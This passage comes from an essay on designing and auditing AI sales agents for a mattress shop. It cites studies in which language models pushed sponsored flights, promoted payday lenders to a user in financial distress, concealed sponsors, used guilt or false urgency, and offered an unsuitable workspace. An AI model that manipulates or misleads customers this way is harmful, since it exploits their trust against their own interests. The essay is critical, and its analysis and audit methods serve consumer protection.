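product fit ≥ τ_f, claim support ≥ τ_c and consumer harm ≤ τ_h.

Qualified progress means bookings, referrals and leads that involve a suitable buyer and that the agent has the authority to arrange. Action misrepresentation means offering to do things the agent can't do, such as reserving a mattress without access to the stock system, and λ sets the penalty for it. Claim support is how well the evidence backs what the agent tells the customer. The three τs are limits that apply however much progress the agent makes.

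Tannenbaum hasn't fitted this proposal to data. Tannenbaum's company has ties to Javo, so it benefits if shops decide they need specialised agents. The formula penalises misrepresentation but doesn't rule it out, so an agent could still make a false offer if it were profitable enough. The formula also doesn't specify whether the fit limit applies to each request or to the average. The shop should apply it to each request, because an agent that averaged 90% could sell 100 unsuitable mattresses in every 1,000, all to its most trusting customers.

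The agent also needs permission not to sell. In one of Tannenbaum's test cases, a buyer wanted a confidential, soundproof space for therapy, and the only product was a shared desk with access to meeting rooms. GPT-5-nano, which had instructions to sell, acknowledged the mismatch but still discussed signing up for the desk while the buyer waited for a private office.

Even a strict fit constraint depends on which needs the agent asks about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a platform can favour a product by asking about the attribute on which it excels. The customer answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from the answers, but the customer gets a worse product because the agent never asked about something they value more. An agent trying to sell off extra-firm mattresses could ask whether the customer likes a supportive bed and skip the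 question about sleeping position. The paper uses a synthetic test, so it doesn't measure how much real shoppers lose this way. A shop can reduce the risk by finalising its list of questions before it knows which mattress it most wants to sell.

### Design choices and their costs

The most useful change is to have the agent wait until questions are answered, rather than until the customer trusts it. The agent keeps a list of what the customer has asked and what it still needs to know, and makes its sales request only when the list is empty. Flattery then doesn't help the agent, because praising the customer's taste doesn't answer any of the questions. The rule slows down customers who arrive ready to buy, because they must still answer the agent's questions, such as how they sleep. The agent might also count a question it dodged as answered, so it should check with the customer before crossing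 anything off.

The way an agent presents its answers can also affect how often it recommends a sponsored product. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a language model acts as a booking assistant for a travel site with airline sponsors. The customer could take a sponsored flight or one at about half the price. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. For two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to 0%.

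Few customers would think to ask for a comparison table, but the mattress agent could show one by default, including the guarantee's exclusions. A table helps less when every option is bad. When a user in financial distress asked for help and the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Comparing lenders wouldn't protect somebody who shouldn't take out a payday loan at all, but a fit constraint could.

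A shop that still wants a trust estimate can let low trust delay a request but never let high trust trigger one. The agent would ask only if the mattress suits the customer, the agent has answered the customer's questions, and the trust estimate p is at least the threshold θ. A friend's recommendation could then start the estimate at 0.80 without setting off an early request. But a low estimate still blocks a sale, which gives the agent a reason to raise the estimate. The shop could limit the agent's response to a low estimate to asking what worries the customer. Reserved customers may never reach the threshold, so the shop should also give them an order button.

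When the agent asks for the sale, it can say who profits: "Shall I order the hybrid? I work for the shop, which makes more on this one than on the foam." This disclosure corrects the belief that a machine has no motive to sell, though the shop will probably lose some sales. Disclosure is a weak safeguard by itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them.

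Customers could also switch the rule off. Dubiel and colleagues suggest letting people turn an agent's unprompted recommendations on and off during a conversation. In their example, the agent asks at the start how much support the user wants, and the user later switches to a mode in which the agent only carries out commands. With the rule off, the mattress agent would stop scoring trust and wait for the customer to bring up ordering. Asking everyone at the start reaches people who would never look for a setting, but it adds a question for customers who only want to know whether foam sags.

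Deleting the trust score after the chat prevents the shop from using it three weeks later or passing it to a lender, but it also destroys the evidence the shop needs to check its own agent. As a compromise, the shop can store the score under a random code instead of the customer's name, add any return or complaint during the 60 nights, and then delete the code that connects the record to the order.

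The last safeguard is a cooling-off period before the order goes through. If the customer agrees to buy at 11:40 p.m., the shop sends a summary the next morning, including the drawbacks, and processes the order only if the customer confirms. The legal right to withdraw from an online purchase requires the customer to act, so this rule also protects people who would not get around to cancelling.

In the earlier example, 20% of tired customers whom the extra-firm mattress doesn't suit notice the problem, so 80 out of 100 say yes. If 70% of those 80 notice it when they are alert the next morning, only 24 confirm. The delay also loses good sales, because some people whom the mattress suits will forget to reply.

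Dubiel and colleagues suggest a quicker check, in which the agent asks customers why they want a product before completing the purchase. An answer such as "Because you told me it would help my shoulder" would expose the mistake immediately. They cite evidence that such questions could reduce compulsive buying, but admit that people may find them confrontational.

### What the model developers allow

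A shop that builds its agent on another company's language model must also follow that company's rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "undermining human autonomy". Version D seems to fall under that ban. But the document also gives developers "broad latitude" and ranks their instructions above those of users. An instruction to wait until trust reaches 0.70 would therefore outrank a user's instructions, and whether the ban overrides it depends on what counts as manipulation.

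OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An agent that waits until a customer is too tired to ask about firmness does the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so developers probably have about as much freedom as before.

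Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, businesses may restrict what Claude does, but Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions.

The two companies differ more on advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to label ads in ChatGPT and keep them from influencing its answers. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no ads. By August, OpenAI had extended advertising to 31 European markets, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). These promises cover the companies' own chatbots, so they don't restrict a mattress agent whose whole conversation promotes one shop's products.

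### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

Several benchmarks test how language models treat users. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern. Three of the models also judged the replies and found dark patterns in 48% of them on average. Rates for the 14 models ranged from 30% to 61%.

Two of the six categories in *DarkBench* are close to selling. Attempts to keep users by fostering a sense of friendship appeared in 77% of the relevant replies, and bias towards the developer's own products in 29%. The prompts were adversarial, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversations. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Kran and colleagues also couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, where a shop would put its trust threshold. *DarkBench* scores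 one reply at a time, so it can't detect an agent that waits for a user's trust before trying to sell.

Newer tests use longer conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten models, using 809 measures on topics from learning to physical safety. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. Most experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The benchmark covers much more than manipulation, so an agent could score well overall and still time its sales requests badly.

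*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of manipulation with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements, and the rest read one-sided information cards. The model either had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt and false urgency, or had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive.

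In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly. An auditor who counted manipulative phrases would still have rated the first version far worse. This matters for a trust threshold because the agent can ask for a sale at a bad moment without using any manipulative phrases.

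### How an outsider could detect the rule

An outsider could test for a hidden threshold by sending the shop a pair of test customers who have the same needs, budget and questions but differ in how much trust they show. One writes, "My sister bought from you and loves hers," and the other, "I've never heard of you." The pair then returns with needs that no mattress in the shop can meet.

| Test customer | Version A | Versions B, C and D |
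|---|---|---|
| Trusting, and a mattress fits | Agent asks once it has answered the questions | Agent asks early |
| Wary, and a mattress fits | Agent asks at the same point | Agent asks later or never |
| Trusting, but nothing fits | Agent never asks | Agent asks, unless the shop has added a fit check |
| Wary, and nothing fits | Agent never asks | Agent asks later or never |

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* offers a template because it runs every case with customers at three levels of trust. It also includes 48 cases in which the company is right to refuse the customer, so an agent can't do well by always conceding. A shop audit likewise needs some customers whom a mattress suits, since otherwise an agent that never sold anything would get a perfect score. The benchmark counts a lie only if the judge can quote it and a program finds the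 quote in the transcript.

Such a test would be affordable because it needs few chats. If the agent asks 60% of trusting customers and 45% of wary ones to buy by the fifth message, about 170 chats with each kind of customer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To look for version D, the auditor could repeat the chats late at night with customers who have stopped asking questions. To distinguish version C from version B, the auditor could count how often the agent volunteers the £30 collection fee and how often it volunteers the guarantee's exclusion of shallow dips.

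The auditor should use the same chat window that customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* warns that chatbots can answer differently through the programming interface that developers use, which weakens any legal evidence collected that way. Simulated customers can also mislead, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated people than with real ones.

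Mistakes in the testing software can be just as serious. On their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave one judging model too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blank verdicts. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. In another test, the judge could see the model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and counted this as disclosure to the customer. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original experiment. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the transcripts by hand.

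An auditor would get a clearer answer from logs than from test customers, and Salvi and colleagues note that these systems are difficult to audit without logs. For each turn, the auditor needs the trust score, the fit checks, any unanswered questions and whether the agent made a request. If the agent makes a request on 3% of turns with a score just below 0.70 and on 85% of turns just above it, it almost certainly has a threshold there. A shop that uses low trust only to delay requests could show the same jump, so the auditor should also look for requests that the agent made after a failed fit check or before answering a question.

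Finally, the auditor could compare what happened to buyers at different levels of trust. These figures are invented:

| Trust score at the request | Returned the mattress | Kept it but regret buying it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70–0.79 | 8% | 6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.90 or more | 7% | 21% |

In the survey of people who kept their mattress, the most trusting customers are over three times as likely to regret the purchase as the least trusting. A shop that looked only at returns would miss this and conclude that it treats everyone equally well. Some customers may not realise that the agent influenced them, so before asking about regret, the auditor could explain to a random half how the agent chose when to ask for the sale. If regret is much higher in that half, the shop has been relying on customers not knowing how the agent timed its request.
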